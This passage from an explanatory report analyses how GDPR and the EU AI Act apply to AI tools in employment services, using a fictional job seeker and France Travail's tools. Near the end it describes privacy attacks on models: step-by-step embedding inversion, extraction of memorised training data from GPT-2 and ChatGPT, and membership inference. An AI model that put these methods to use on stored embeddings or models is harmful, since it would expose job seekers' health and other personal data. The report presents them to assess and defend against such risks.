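Before the model runs, an ordinary database query removes courses that are more than 40 minutes away, meet on Fridays or involve lifting more than 10 kg. This leaves 210. The embedding search then selects the 15 closest to stock control, and the model receives their descriptions with this request:

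"Rank these courses for a client with 11 years of warehouse work, four of them as a shift supervisor. The client has a forklift licence, has used stock-control software and wants an office job in stock control."

The health limitation still affects the result, but the model never receives it. Even "no heavy lifting" would have hinted at a medical problem, and the model might have repeated it in a summary that the adviser then forwarded to a training provider. Fewer parts of the system now handle the health data, but the service still processes them when it runs the query, so it needs an exception under Article 9.

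The query can only filter on what the catalogue records. If a course includes a week of practical work in a depot and nobody has recorded the lifting involved, the filter will not exclude it. The CNIL recommended putting courses from different databases into the same format so that the tool would not overlook some of them. This would also make filters like these more reliable. In any case, the adviser knows about Irma's back and can read 15 course descriptions with that in mind.

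Irma's career may still identify her, as it could in the training copy. The service could write "over ten years" instead of "11 years" and leave out the forklift licence, which is of little use for office work. It should compare the rankings before and after these changes, as it did with the training fields.

### What filters miss

The reduced version works because the software assembles most of the input. When advisers write freely, the service has to rely on filters, and a list of blocked words will make mistakes in both directions:

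| Text in the prompt | Likely result with a word list | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "She has depression" | Blocked | The word is on the list |
| "She has depresion" | Missed | Spelling mistake |
| "Sees a specialist every Tuesday, tired afterwards" | Missed | No single word is medical enough to block |
| "Wants Fridays free for prayers" | Missed if the list has only names of religions | The religion is implied |
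| "Worked for six years as a cancer nurse" | Blocked | The word describes her job, not her health |

The last error will be common in an employment service, where many people have worked in hospitals, care homes, churches or trade unions. Some of those jobs do reveal sensitive facts. For example, a former union official was presumably a union member, and a filter can't remove that fact without removing part of the work history.

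Blocking individual words also does not stop someone from inferring facts that the text does not state. The CNIL and France Travail identified sex inferred from surnames as a possible source of bias in Conseils Personnalisés. A tool with no field for sex can therefore still receive information about it.

A filter that analyses whole sentences should do better than a word list, but even a small error rate produces many mistakes across thousands of prompts. Suppose Veldania's advisers write 10,000 prompts a day, of which 800 mention someone's health. A filter that catches 90% of these misses 80 a day, or 17,600 in a year of 220 working days. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,200 prompts, it produces 460 false alarms a day alongside 720 correct alerts. Almost two in five alerts would be wrong, and advisers would soon get used to dismissing them.

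The service can only measure these rates by checking prompts that passed the filter, so it has a reason to keep them. France Travail had a similar reason, since stored prompts would let it test the tool's performance and look for bias in the recommendations. The CNIL did not object in principle, but said France Travail would need an adequate legal basis for keeping prompts for these purposes, an analysis under Article 6(4) of whether the new purpose was compatible with recommending courses, and a suitable retention period. It also wanted the case for keeping prompts weighed against the measures that minimise and protect what advisers enter.

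This is a reason to store reduced requests like the one for Irma, which are useful for auditing rankings and contain little that could embarrass her. To test the filter, advisers could write several hundred realistic prompts about fictional clients. These will probably be tidier than real prompts, so the service may also need a small sample of real ones, which it should delete as soon as someone has counted the errors.

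### ChatFT and MatchFT

It is unclear whether France Travail deployed Conseils Personnalisés. The CNIL's recommendations cover only the project stage, and two later accounts of France Travail's AI do not mention the tool. 24matins' *France Travail déploie l'IA à grande échelle, les syndicats alertent* (June 2026) and *France Travail makes AI a new accelerator*, by Sopra Steria, a supplier, concentrate on ChatFT, a writing and search assistant for staff, and MatchFT, which contacts candidates about vacancies. France Travail uses Mistral's models for both, as Davies (2025) reported when the partnership was announced.

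ChatFT has been available to all advisers since the end of 2024, and Sopra Steria says 30,000 employees use it daily. It drafts emails, summarises documents and interviews, and is connected to France Travail's data. In a December 2025 report on France Travail's AI, the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training repeats the agency's assurance that ChatFT prevents leaks because it is a closed system on internal infrastructure. That would meet the CNIL's concern about external hosting. But the assurance comes from a 2024 France Travail web page, published before the partnership with Mistral became public, and it does not cover how much of a client's file the model reads.

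That question is most pressing for Neo, a ChatFT module that lets advisers query the information system in ordinary language. France Travail began testing it in two regions in October 2024. According to the Japanese institute, by June 2025 it aimed to open job seekers' files, and eventually all its applications and data, to such questions. A tool like this can answer some questions without giving the model the whole file. If an adviser asks whether Irma has a forklift licence, the model can turn the question into a database query without seeing her record, and the database can return one field. It is much harder to limit the data this way for broader questions, such as why she has not found work.

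Another module, ChatFT Écoute, summarises interviews held by phone or in person. France Travail is testing it in six regions and plans to extend it nationally in 2027, 24matins reports. Sopra Steria says the tool transcribes conversations without recording them. Not keeping the audio protects clients, but a transcript can contain everything a client says about illness, family or debts, most of which an adviser taking notes leaves out. If the summary goes into the client's file, other tools that read the file can also use it. The service should therefore delete the transcript once the adviser has approved the summary, and give the summary fixed headings. A representative of the FSU union fears that the tool will standardise interview conclusions. Fixed headings would make that more likely, but they would also keep out many stray remarks.

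MatchFT has the narrower task of selecting candidates for a vacancy from their files and asking them by text message about their interest, availability, mobility, experience and salary expectations. The questions concern a particular job, and the answers can replace guesses based on old data. But candidates reply in free text, and someone who cannot work nights may explain that they have dialysis in the evening. The software could offer numbered answers, or convert each reply into "available" or "unavailable" and delete the explanation. In a 2025 test covering 87 branches, candidates took 19 minutes on average to answer the first message. The Japanese institute reported that France Travail had planned to start a national rollout at the end of that year, but 24matins still described MatchFT as a test in June 2026.

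Public information does not show which fields each of these tools reads. A CGT union representative at the agency complained to 24matins that there was no map of its AI uses. The CNIL had recommended mapping every category of personal data that feeds a generative tool. Some of this work may be under way, since a tender notice in the official procurement bulletin, BOAMP (2026), sought help creating and updating France Travail's data protection impact assessments.

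Such a map would be especially important for the planned generative tool that checks people's job searches. The internal document that La Quadrature du Net published lists the "detection of weak signals" among the aims. With Conseils Personnalisés, the teams could reject a field because it did not help anyone choose a course, but it is hard to rule out that a field contains a weak signal, since a cancelled appointment or a remark in an interview report might count as one. France Travail would first have to define the signals it is looking for and show that they matter, and could then restrict the tool to the fields that contain them.

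## Sensitive data and testing for discrimination

Veldania's service dropped sex, country of birth and health limitations from its training data because the matching model ranked vacancies almost as well without them. The service may still need such fields to check whether the model discriminates. Using data on sex for this is fairly simple, but using data on health or ethnic origin is difficult because both are special categories and require an exception under Article 9.

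### The exceptions an employment service might use

Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions, of which five are plausible for an employment service:

| Exception | Possible use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Explicit consent | A private agency asks about a lifting limit so that it can avoid unsuitable jobs | The person must be free to refuse, which is doubtful at a public employment office |
| (b) Employment, social security and social protection law | A public service takes health into account when it places someone | Needs a basis in EU or national law, or a collective agreement, with safeguards |
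| (e) Data the person has manifestly made public | A union post on someone's public profile | Telling an adviser something does not make it public |
| (g) Substantial public interest | The Austrian service's use of health data | Needs a proportionate law with safeguards |
| (j) Research and statistics | A study of placement rates for disabled people | Needs a law, and the safeguards in Article 89 |

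An exception covers only the purpose it was written for. A law that lets the service use Irma Holt's lifting limit to rule out heavy jobs does not automatically let it use the same limit to train or audit a model.

### Fields that reveal sensitive facts

Article 9 covers data that reveal ethnic origin, religion or union membership, so a record can contain sensitive data even if it has no field for any of these.

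| Entry in a record | What it may reveal | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| "No lifting above 10 kg" | Health | States it |
| Registered disability | Health | States it |
| Branch secretary of a trade union | Union membership | Almost certain |
| "Wants Fridays free for prayers" | Religion | Almost certain |
| Six years teaching at a Catholic school | Religion | Weak, since such schools also employ people of other faiths |
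| Born in Morocco | Ethnic origin | Weak on its own |
| No job from 2019 to 2021 | Illness, but also childcare, study or prison | Weak on its own |

The Court of Justice reads the prohibition broadly. In August 2022 it held that publishing the name of someone's spouse or partner in a declaration of interests fell under Article 9, because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation. In October 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though the customer might be buying for someone else.

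If applied as broadly as possible, these rulings would make almost every CV sensitive data. Under a more workable reading, whether a CV entry is sensitive depends on how reliably it reveals a sensitive fact and what the service does with it. For example, a two-year career gap reveals little unless a program uses it to guess that the person was ill.

Using free text is harder to defend. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court held that if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition applies to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. An adviser's note that mentions both a forklift course and a back problem could easily be such a set.

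The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would relax the rule for AI by adding an exception, in Article 9(2)(k) and 9(5), for developing and operating AI systems. A discussion paper from the Council of the EU lists this exception among the points for debate. The Council's version would cover only incidental, residual sensitive data in training sets. According to Cornelißen, a controller that cannot delete this data for technical reasons would have to keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

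In comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality and may fragment the law. The objection has merit, because the same adviser's note would get no such exception in an ordinary database. The slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* report that the EU's data protection authorities asked for clarity about how far the exception reaches.

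The answer would decide whether an employment service could train a model on advisers' notes. One stray religious remark among 400,000 descriptions of skills is plausibly incidental. But if advisers regularly write about illness in a notes field, the service knows the field contains health data and can hardly call that data residual. Leaving the notes out avoids the problem. The exception would not cover discrimination tests either, because they use sensitive data on purpose.

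### Why removing a field does not remove its effect

Sex and age are not special categories under the GDPR, but EU equality law prohibits discrimination on both grounds in access to work and vocational training, as it does for ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Because the law also prohibits indirect discrimination, a model can discriminate unlawfully without using any of these characteristics as an input. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

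Suppose 2,000 equally qualified clients in Veldania's capital looked for work as shift supervisors, half from ethnic group A and half from group B. In both of the city's districts, employers hired 50% of group A but only 30% of group B. The service does not record ethnicity, and to keep the arithmetic simple, its model's only input is the district.

| District | Group A hired | Group B hired | Model's estimate for everyone there |
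|---|---|---|---|
| Westside | 400 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 46% |
| Eastside | 100 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 34% |

The employers' discrimination appears in the model as a difference between districts. If the service shows supervisor vacancies only to new clients whose estimate is above 40%, everyone in Westside sees them and nobody in Eastside does. With the same pattern of residence, 80% of group A and 20% of group B see the vacancies, a gap of 60 percentage points.

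A model that used ethnicity would have estimated 50% for group A and 30% for group B, and the gap would have been 100 points. Leaving ethnicity out therefore narrowed the gap, but most of it remained. Removing the district as well would solve the problem here, but real records contain many correlated fields, and the service needs location to calculate travel times.

The service cannot detect this gap because it does not know who belongs to which group. It could ask its clients, but it would then hold a list of their ethnic origins, which a thief could sell and a future government could misuse.

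### What the regulators found in Norway and France

Both sandbox projects ran into this conflict. NAV tested its sick-leave model by comparing results across groups, including groups defined by sex, age and diagnosis. The NAV report distinguishes between testing with data the model already uses and adding new data only for the test. Data in the model are already part of the basis for deciding what follow-up a person gets. NAV must assess afresh whether using new data is lawful, and people can reasonably expect it not to feed irrelevant facts about them into the model.

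The distinction makes legal sense, but it means that a service that has carefully minimised its data can test for bias against fewer groups. NAV could look for bias against people with certain diagnoses because its model used diagnoses. The report suggests that anonymised or synthetic data might help, but the project did not examine this in depth.

NAV also had to choose which groups to compare, since it could not test every identity in Norwegian society. It discussed the choice with the country's equality and anti-discrimination ombud. The report says that people with a combination of characteristics may be treated worse than people with only one of them, and suggests also including people with addictions, care duties or low economic status.

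NAV also judged that calling someone to an unnecessary meeting was less serious than leaving out someone who needed one. Similarly, in job matching, a person who is never shown a suitable vacancy may miss out on a job, whereas seeing an unsuitable one wastes only a minute. Veldania's service should therefore measure how often its list left out the job a person eventually took, and compare that rate between groups.

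The French regulator, the CNIL, was more categorical in its advice on Conseils Personnalisés, stating that the GDPR does not lift the ban on using sensitive data to audit an AI system. France Travail would have to test with non-sensitive data that might still lead to discrimination. The two teams identified sex inferred from surnames, certain location data, and sensitive details of people's careers and private lives as possible sources of bias.

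An analysis of the data the tool processes found no particular risk of discrimination in its planned use. Reviewing inputs is useful, but it cannot rule out a gap like the one between Westside and Eastside, which only appears when someone compares outcomes.

The CNIL's statement concerns only the GDPR. Article 9(2)(g) allows another law to authorise such tests, and in December 2024 the CNIL expected that the AI Act might do so in well-defined cases.

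### The AI Act's permission for bias testing

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, as Mondaq notes. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. An employment service that builds its own matching model is both, but one that buys a finished model is normally only a deployer. The Act therefore gave a service that was only a deployer no permission to test the model with sensitive data, even though the service had the clients and knew their outcomes.

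The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a. Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, but does not require them to do any testing. They may rely on the permission only where the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The recitals describe bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest, which ties the permission to Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR.

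Processing must be strictly necessary, and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and state-of-the-art measures such as pseudonymisation protect the data.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
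- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The EU's data protection authorities asked for a strict necessity requirement, a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, from the technology law society SCL, reports that the Council then reinstated strict necessity in its negotiating position. The final text keeps this requirement.

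The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Article 4a is in a chapter of the Act that applies from 2 February 2025, and *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*, from Digital Policy Alert, gives the same date for the extended permission. But the article did not exist in 2025, so a service would be wise not to rely on it for tests it ran before July 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems of the kind used in recruitment start only on 2 December 2027. The legislature made the permission available earlier so that providers could prepare.

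The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from Article 4a and one other article. Article 4a's conditions apply in addition to the GDPR's own, so a service should still identify a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, even though the recitals call the permission in Article 4a a legal basis. Article 4a also does not force anyone to disclose their ethnicity.

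The deletion rule can also make it hard to test a model that the service retrains every month. Each new version may have a new bias, but the service may already have deleted the data needed to detect it.

### Ways to test with less sensitive data

Because the AI Act permits sensitive data only where other data would not be effective, a service has to consider the alternatives first. Applied to the supervisor vacancies, where the true gap is 60 points, they give very different answers:

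| Method | Estimated gap | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional records that differ only in name | 0 points | The model reads the district, not the name |
| District as a proxy for ethnicity | 100 points | The model reads the proxy itself |
| Voluntary survey with uneven response | 47 points | Too few replies from group B in Eastside |
| Statistics office adds ethnicity from its own data | About 60 points | Missing or wrong links between records |

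Fictional records involve no personal data and are cheap to produce. They are more useful for testing a language model, whose output may change with a foreign name, than a model with fixed input fields. They miss discrimination that arises through where people live unless they reproduce the real link between ethnicity and district, which has to be learned from data about real people.

A proxy is an ordinary field that stands in for the missing one. Treating Westside as group A and Eastside as group B would be right for 80% of these clients. For the employers' past hiring, this would understate the gap, because misclassified people pull the two averages together. If hiring depends on the group and not on the district, then:

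measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

Here a and b are the shares of people in each district who belong to the group that district stands for. The result is 20 × (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 12 points, which matches the difference between 46% and 34%. But for the model's own recommendations, the same proxy overstates the gap as 100 points instead of 60. A service therefore cannot assume it knows whether a proxy overstates or understates a gap.

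The GDPR also limits the use of proxies to test for discrimination. Comparing results by district follows the CNIL's advice and doesn't label any individual. Guessing each client's ethnicity from their surname creates new sensitive data, which Article 9 probably covers even when the guesses are unreliable.

In a voluntary survey, clients state their own ethnicity, and the service keeps the answers from their advisers. Explicit consent is more convincing here than at registration, because clients lose nothing by refusing. However, the results can be misleading if some clients are less likely to reply than others. The 47 points in the table are based on half the clients answering, except for group B in Eastside, where only a quarter do. Then 100 of the 300 replies from group B come from people who see the vacancies, so the share of the group who see them appears to be 33% instead of 20%. Giving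 extra weight to replies from Eastside barely changes the estimate, because the service does not know which group the people who didn't reply belong to.

Small samples add random error. With 400 replies from each group, the margin of error can reach about 7 percentage points. That is enough to find a gap of 60 points but could easily miss one of 5. The service would need roughly 1,600 replies per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

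The service could use a trusted third party to test for discrimination without asking job-seekers their ethnicity. It would send pseudonymised recommendations to the national statistics office, which would add ethnicity from its own data and return only totals. Recent arrivals may be missing from the office's files, and if they fare worst, the totals will look too favourable. The method is unavailable in countries such as France, where the census does not ask about ethnicity.

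A service that collects ethnicity data under Article 4a may not give an outside auditor access to them. If the statistics office already holds such data, they can stay there, but the office needs its own legal authority to run the test. It is less clear whether a cloud company that stores the service's test data counts as an "other party" under Article 4a. The GDPR excludes processors from its definition of "third party", but Article 4a doesn't use that term.

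Veldania's service could begin by testing for discrimination by sex and age. These data need a legal basis but no Article 9 exception, and the service could keep them in a test store that the matching model cannot read. It could then compare results across districts and, if they look suspicious, survey its clients about ethnicity. If the answers confirm a gap between ethnic groups, the service could replace district with travel time to each vacancy in the model's inputs, retrain the model and compare the groups again before deleting the answers.

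## When records, embeddings and trained models count as personal data

The limits described so far apply only to personal data. If Veldania's service could make its records anonymous, it could train on them, keep them indefinitely and give them away without regard to the GDPR. Removing names is not enough to make records anonymous. The service must also consider the embeddings it computes from CVs and the weights of its trained models, since both can reveal facts about job seekers.

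### Identifiable, pseudonymised and anonymous data

A person is identifiable if somebody can distinguish them from other people, using the data alone or with further information. Under Article 4(5) of the GDPR, data are pseudonymised if nobody can attribute them to a specific person without additional information, which the controller keeps separately and protects. Veldania's histories that use random codes instead of client numbers are pseudonymised, and the table of codes is the additional information. Data are anonymous if they do not relate to a person, or if nobody can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used.

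That last phrase comes from Recital 26, which mentions the cost, the time and the available technology. The risk of identification does not have to be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, interpret the test fairly strictly:

- Someone who cannot re-identify people but could easily hire a firm to do it has the means.
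- A lack of motive is a poor argument, because motives change and people also identify others by accident.
- A legal ban on re-identification counts only if it really restrains the people concerned, and a contract clause is not a legal ban.
- AI agents are likely to make re-identification cheaper and faster, so an old assessment can become wrong.

Under the draft, data are anonymous if no record has a unique combination of values, nobody can link a record to data about the same person elsewhere, and nobody can infer something specific and meaningful about an individual. Data that fail one of these three criteria may still be anonymous, but the controller has to investigate further. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, so the final text may differ.

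### Finding Irma Holt without her name

Suppose Veldania's service copies the records of its 50,000 current clients and deletes names, client numbers and street addresses. It keeps each person's occupation, postcode and year of birth, along with the rest of the record. Somebody who knows these three facts about Irma can search the file:

| What the person knows | Matching records |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50,000 |
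| She was a warehouse supervisor | 300 |
| She also lives in postcode 4071 | 4 |
| She was also born in 1974 | 1 |

The three facts single Irma out, even though none of them is unusual, because they can combine in so many ways. With 300 occupations, 250 postcodes and 45 birth years, there are 3,375,000 possible combinations for 50,000 people. If clients were spread among them at random, about 98.5% would have a unique combination. The real share would be lower, since people cluster in common jobs and large towns, but still high. Anyone who finds Irma's row can read about her benefit and her 10 kg lifting limit.

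A unique row does not always identify a person. A stranger who finds one warehouse supervisor born in 1974 in the file cannot be certain that it is Irma, because Orrin may have others who never registered with the service. A neighbour who knows that Irma is out of work and registered can be certain. Whether the file is anonymous therefore depends partly on who could obtain it.

The service could use 30 occupational groups, 25 districts and nine age bands instead. That gives 6,750 combinations, with an average of about seven people in each. But a beekeeper in a thinly populated district may still be the only person in a combination. According to the EDPB, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If one person remains identifiable and the service does not handle that record separately, it has to treat the whole file as personal data.

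Groups can also reveal information about their members. If all seven people in Irma's group have a health limitation, the neighbour learns that she has one without working out which row is hers.

The stripped file remains personal data for the service itself in any case, because the service still has the original register and can match the rows to names.

### EDPS v SRB

In *EDPS v SRB* (Case C-413/23 P, 2025), the Court of Justice considered how far the classification of data as personal depends on who holds it. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the table linking the codes to people.

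Several people complained that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, upheld their complaint. The General Court annulled that decision in 2023 because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back.

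The Court held that a personal opinion relates to its author, so the comments met the first half of the definition of personal data. On the second half, identifiability, it held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for everyone, so the same file can be personal data for its sender but anonymous for its recipient. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the table, but might not be for Deloitte if the safeguards really prevented it from identifying their authors, including by comparing the comments with other information.

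This did not help the SRB, because the Court assessed the duty to tell people about recipients from the controller's viewpoint at the time of collection, when the SRB knew who everyone was (Clifford Chance, *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB*, 2025). If Veldania's service plans to give coded records to a university, it must tell Irma, even if the university could never identify her.

The case concerned the EU institutions' own data protection regulation, but the law firm Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that that law's definitions are the same as the GDPR's.

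### What remains disputed

The *SRB* judgment sets a narrower test for personal data than the EDPB's draft guidance. *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) predates the ruling, and no final version had appeared by June 2026. Under the draft, data remain personal if the controller "or someone else" can link them to an individual, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). After *SRB*, someone else's ability to make that link counts only if the recipient has a realistic way of using that person's knowledge. The EDPB consulted 115 participants on its anonymisation and pseudonymisation guidelines after the judgment, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026).

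The newer draft on anonymisation accepts the relative test but makes an exception for processors. If a cloud company handles coded records on the service's instructions, the EDPB considers them personal data for the company too, even if it cannot identify anyone. Otherwise, controllers could avoid the GDPR's protections by outsourcing. That reason is sensible, but critics can point to the wording of *SRB*. Deloitte was also working for the SRB, yet the Court looked at what Deloitte itself could find out. The Court did not rule on whether Deloitte was a processor, so the judgment does not settle the point.

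A likely onward transfer can also make data personal for the sender. Suppose a research firm cannot identify Veldania's clients but is reasonably likely to pass the file to a recruitment agency that can. Under the draft guidelines, the data are then personal for the agency and, indirectly, for the research firm. A recipient that wants to treat a file as anonymous therefore has to control who receives it next.

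The Digital Omnibus could change some of this. The Commission proposed adding a relative test to the definition of personal data, under which the research firm's data would not have become personal merely because a possible later recipient could identify people. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data cease to be personal. The EU's data protection authorities replied that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", and that the Commission should not decide the scope of data protection law, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

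The Council's first compromise removed both changes, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. A separate article on pseudonymisation then appeared in the drafts as Article 29a, and it became Article 25a in the position of October 2026. As Cornelißen describes it:

- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for a third party that cannot identify the person.
- Passing them to somebody who can identify the person is processing of personal data again.
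- Anyone who processes the data on a controller's behalf always remains subject to the GDPR.
- The EDPB is to explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice.

This would mostly write *SRB* into the GDPR and settle the dispute about processors in the EDPB's favour. The law firm Noerr objected to the earlier version in *Digital Omnibus* (2026), arguing that rules on pseudonymisation leave the scope of the GDPR uncertain and hold back data-driven innovation. Noerr has a point, because a company would still have to work out whether it "can" identify someone. But the Commission's definition would have required the same assessment of likely means, and shortening the definition cannot make Irma's row harder to recognise.

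Article 25a would change little for Veldania's service, which has the table of codes. A company that buys the service's coded records to train a model would benefit more, provided the records do not single people out as Irma's did.

### How text can be recovered from an embedding

An embedding looks anonymous. Irma's CV might become a list of 768 numbers, and nobody can read a forklift licence in them. But similar texts get similar numbers, and an attacker can use this to work backwards:

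1. The attacker obtains an embedding and guesses a text that might have produced it.
2. They compute the guess's own embedding with the same embedding model.
3. A program compares the two embeddings and corrects the guess to bring them closer together.
4. The program repeats this until the embeddings almost coincide.

In an invented example, Irma's note reads "Back still painful. Wants Fridays free for prayers." The embedding of the guess "Has pain, prefers short weeks" might have a similarity of 0.78 to the stolen one, where 1 means that both point in the same direction. "Back pain, wants Fridays off" might reach 0.91, and the exact words 1.00. The attacker does not need to know the note beforehand, because they can tell from the score whether each correction helped.

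Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues demonstrated the method in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Their program recovered 92% of 32-token texts (roughly 24 words each) exactly. From embeddings of short extracts from clinical notes, it recovered 89% of the full names. But at the time, the team had to train the correcting program on millions of texts for each embedding model and query that model many times, and the attack did much worse on longer texts.

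Research in 2025 removed several of these obstacles. Chen, Xu and Bjerva presented ALGEN, a method that partly succeeds with a single known pair of a text and its embedding, and gets close to its best performance with about 1,000 pairs. An employee who can submit CVs to a matching system and see their embeddings could collect that many in an afternoon. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov developed a method that does not need training for each embedding model, although it recovers the main content of a text rather than its exact words.

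Jha, Zhang and colleagues went further in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They assumed that the attacker has only embeddings and does not know which model produced them. Their program learned to translate these into the embeddings of a familiar model without any matching examples, reaching similarities of up to 0.92 with the true ones. For some pairs of models, they could then extract information from a set of company emails, from 80% of them in the best case, though "information" may mean an email's subject rather than every detail. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a stolen embedding is useless without the model that made it.

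Morris and colleagues found in 2023 that adding a little random noise to embeddings spoiled their reconstructions of the text while barely affecting search. But the ALGEN paper tested several defences, including noise, and found none effective against its attack. A service that adds noise should therefore test it against current attacks instead of relying on the 2023 result.

### When an embedding store needs the protection of the CVs

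An embedding is personal data as long as Veldania's service stores it with a client number, even if nobody can reverse it. Irma's embedding describes her work history, and the service uses it to decide which vacancies to show her. Reversibility matters when the service wants to remove the client numbers, share the embeddings or store them with weaker security than the CVs.

How much an attacker can recover from an embedding depends partly on the length of the text. A single embedding of a 600-word CV loses information, so an attacker would probably recover only the CV's general content and some of the facts. But many search systems split documents into passages and embed each one separately, and attackers can recover text of that length well. Advisers' notes are often that short already, and they contain the most sensitive details.

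Someone who already has Irma's CV can link her to an embedding without reconstructing the CV from it. Suppose an employer has the CV she once sent, the embedding model and a leaked copy of the store without client numbers. The employer can embed the CV and look for a nearly identical entry. If there is one, the employer learns that she is registered with the employment service, and also learns any benefit status or health code stored with the entry. The store therefore fails the EDPB's linkage criterion.

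A store of text embeddings therefore needs the same access limits, deletion dates and security as the source CVs and notes. If the notes reveal a job seeker's health or religion, the service should assume that Article 9 covers their embeddings too.

The answer can differ for embeddings that contain very little information. In the simplified model from the start, Irma's vector is (3, 1, 2), and thousands of other people might have the same one. Without a client number, that vector would not identify her or reveal her lifting limit. In the French system, however, nearly every job seeker probably has a unique list of 872 numbers. Before treating a store of embeddings as less sensitive, a service should count how many people share each vector, try to match known CVs to the vectors and try to recover CV text from them. It should repeat these tests as attacks improve.

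### What a trained model can reveal

A model's weights are further removed from any one person than an embedding, but they can still reveal personal data in several ways.

Memorisation means that a model has retained something specific from its training data, not only a general pattern. One can see the difference by imagining the model trained twice, with and without one person's record. Suppose a matching model puts the chance that Pavel Dorn, the former bus driver, would take a certain job at 31%, and at 30% when trained without his record. The estimate comes from data on other bus drivers. But if a language model trained on advisers' notes completes "Pavel Dorn gave up driving because of" with "epilepsy" 62% of the time, and almost never does so when trained without his file, that answer comes from his record.

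The EDPB proposes a similar comparison in its draft guidelines to test whether an inference depends on one person's data. In its example, a bank finds a pattern in old loans and applies it to a new applicant. The resulting estimate is personal data about the applicant, but that does not make the old dataset personal data about them.

Extraction means getting memorised training data out of a model. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early language model, and confirmed that 604 of 1,800 promising samples contained memorised training text, including some people's contact details. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted over 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about 200 dollars, partly by asking it to repeat one word forever. Training ChatGPT to behave as a helpful assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it. Larger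 models memorise more, and they are much more likely to reproduce text that occurs many times in the training data.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person was in the training data. It works because models usually make smaller errors on records they were trained on. An attacker can train comparison models with and without records like Pavel's, and check which group the real model resembles. If the service trained the model only on people with a registered disability, finding that Pavel was in the training data reveals that he has one.

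How serious this is depends on false alarms. Suppose Veldania has a million working-age adults and the service trained on 40,000 of them. An attack flags 10% of those 40,000:

| False alarms among the other 960,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 9,600 | 29% |
| 0.01% | 4,000 | 96 | 98% |

Both attacks miss nine in ten of the people in the training data, so an average over everyone would make them look weak. But the second attack is almost always right about the 4,000 people it identifies.

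Membership inference has so far worked poorly against large language models for most of their training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a strong attack on models with up to a billion weights. In practical settings, it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those models were trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it used only once. Memorisation is more likely when a service fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on its own data), because the dataset is typically small and the service may go through it several times.

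### The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024

In December 2024, the EDPB answered questions from the Irish regulator about AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024*. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model that is designed to provide information about people in its training data is clearly not. For other models, both of these must be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used:

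- the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data from the model's answers, intentionally or not.

The test considers all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous needs evidence. The EDPB suggests documenting how the developer selected and reduced the data, how it trained the model and how well the model resisted known attacks. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one record, can be part of that evidence.

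The opinion also considers whether a controller may use a model that somebody trained unlawfully:

| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data and the same controller uses it | Depends on the case; the lack of a legal basis for training can weaken a later claim to legitimate interests |
| The model contains personal data and another controller uses it | That controller should check how the developer obtained the data and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement |
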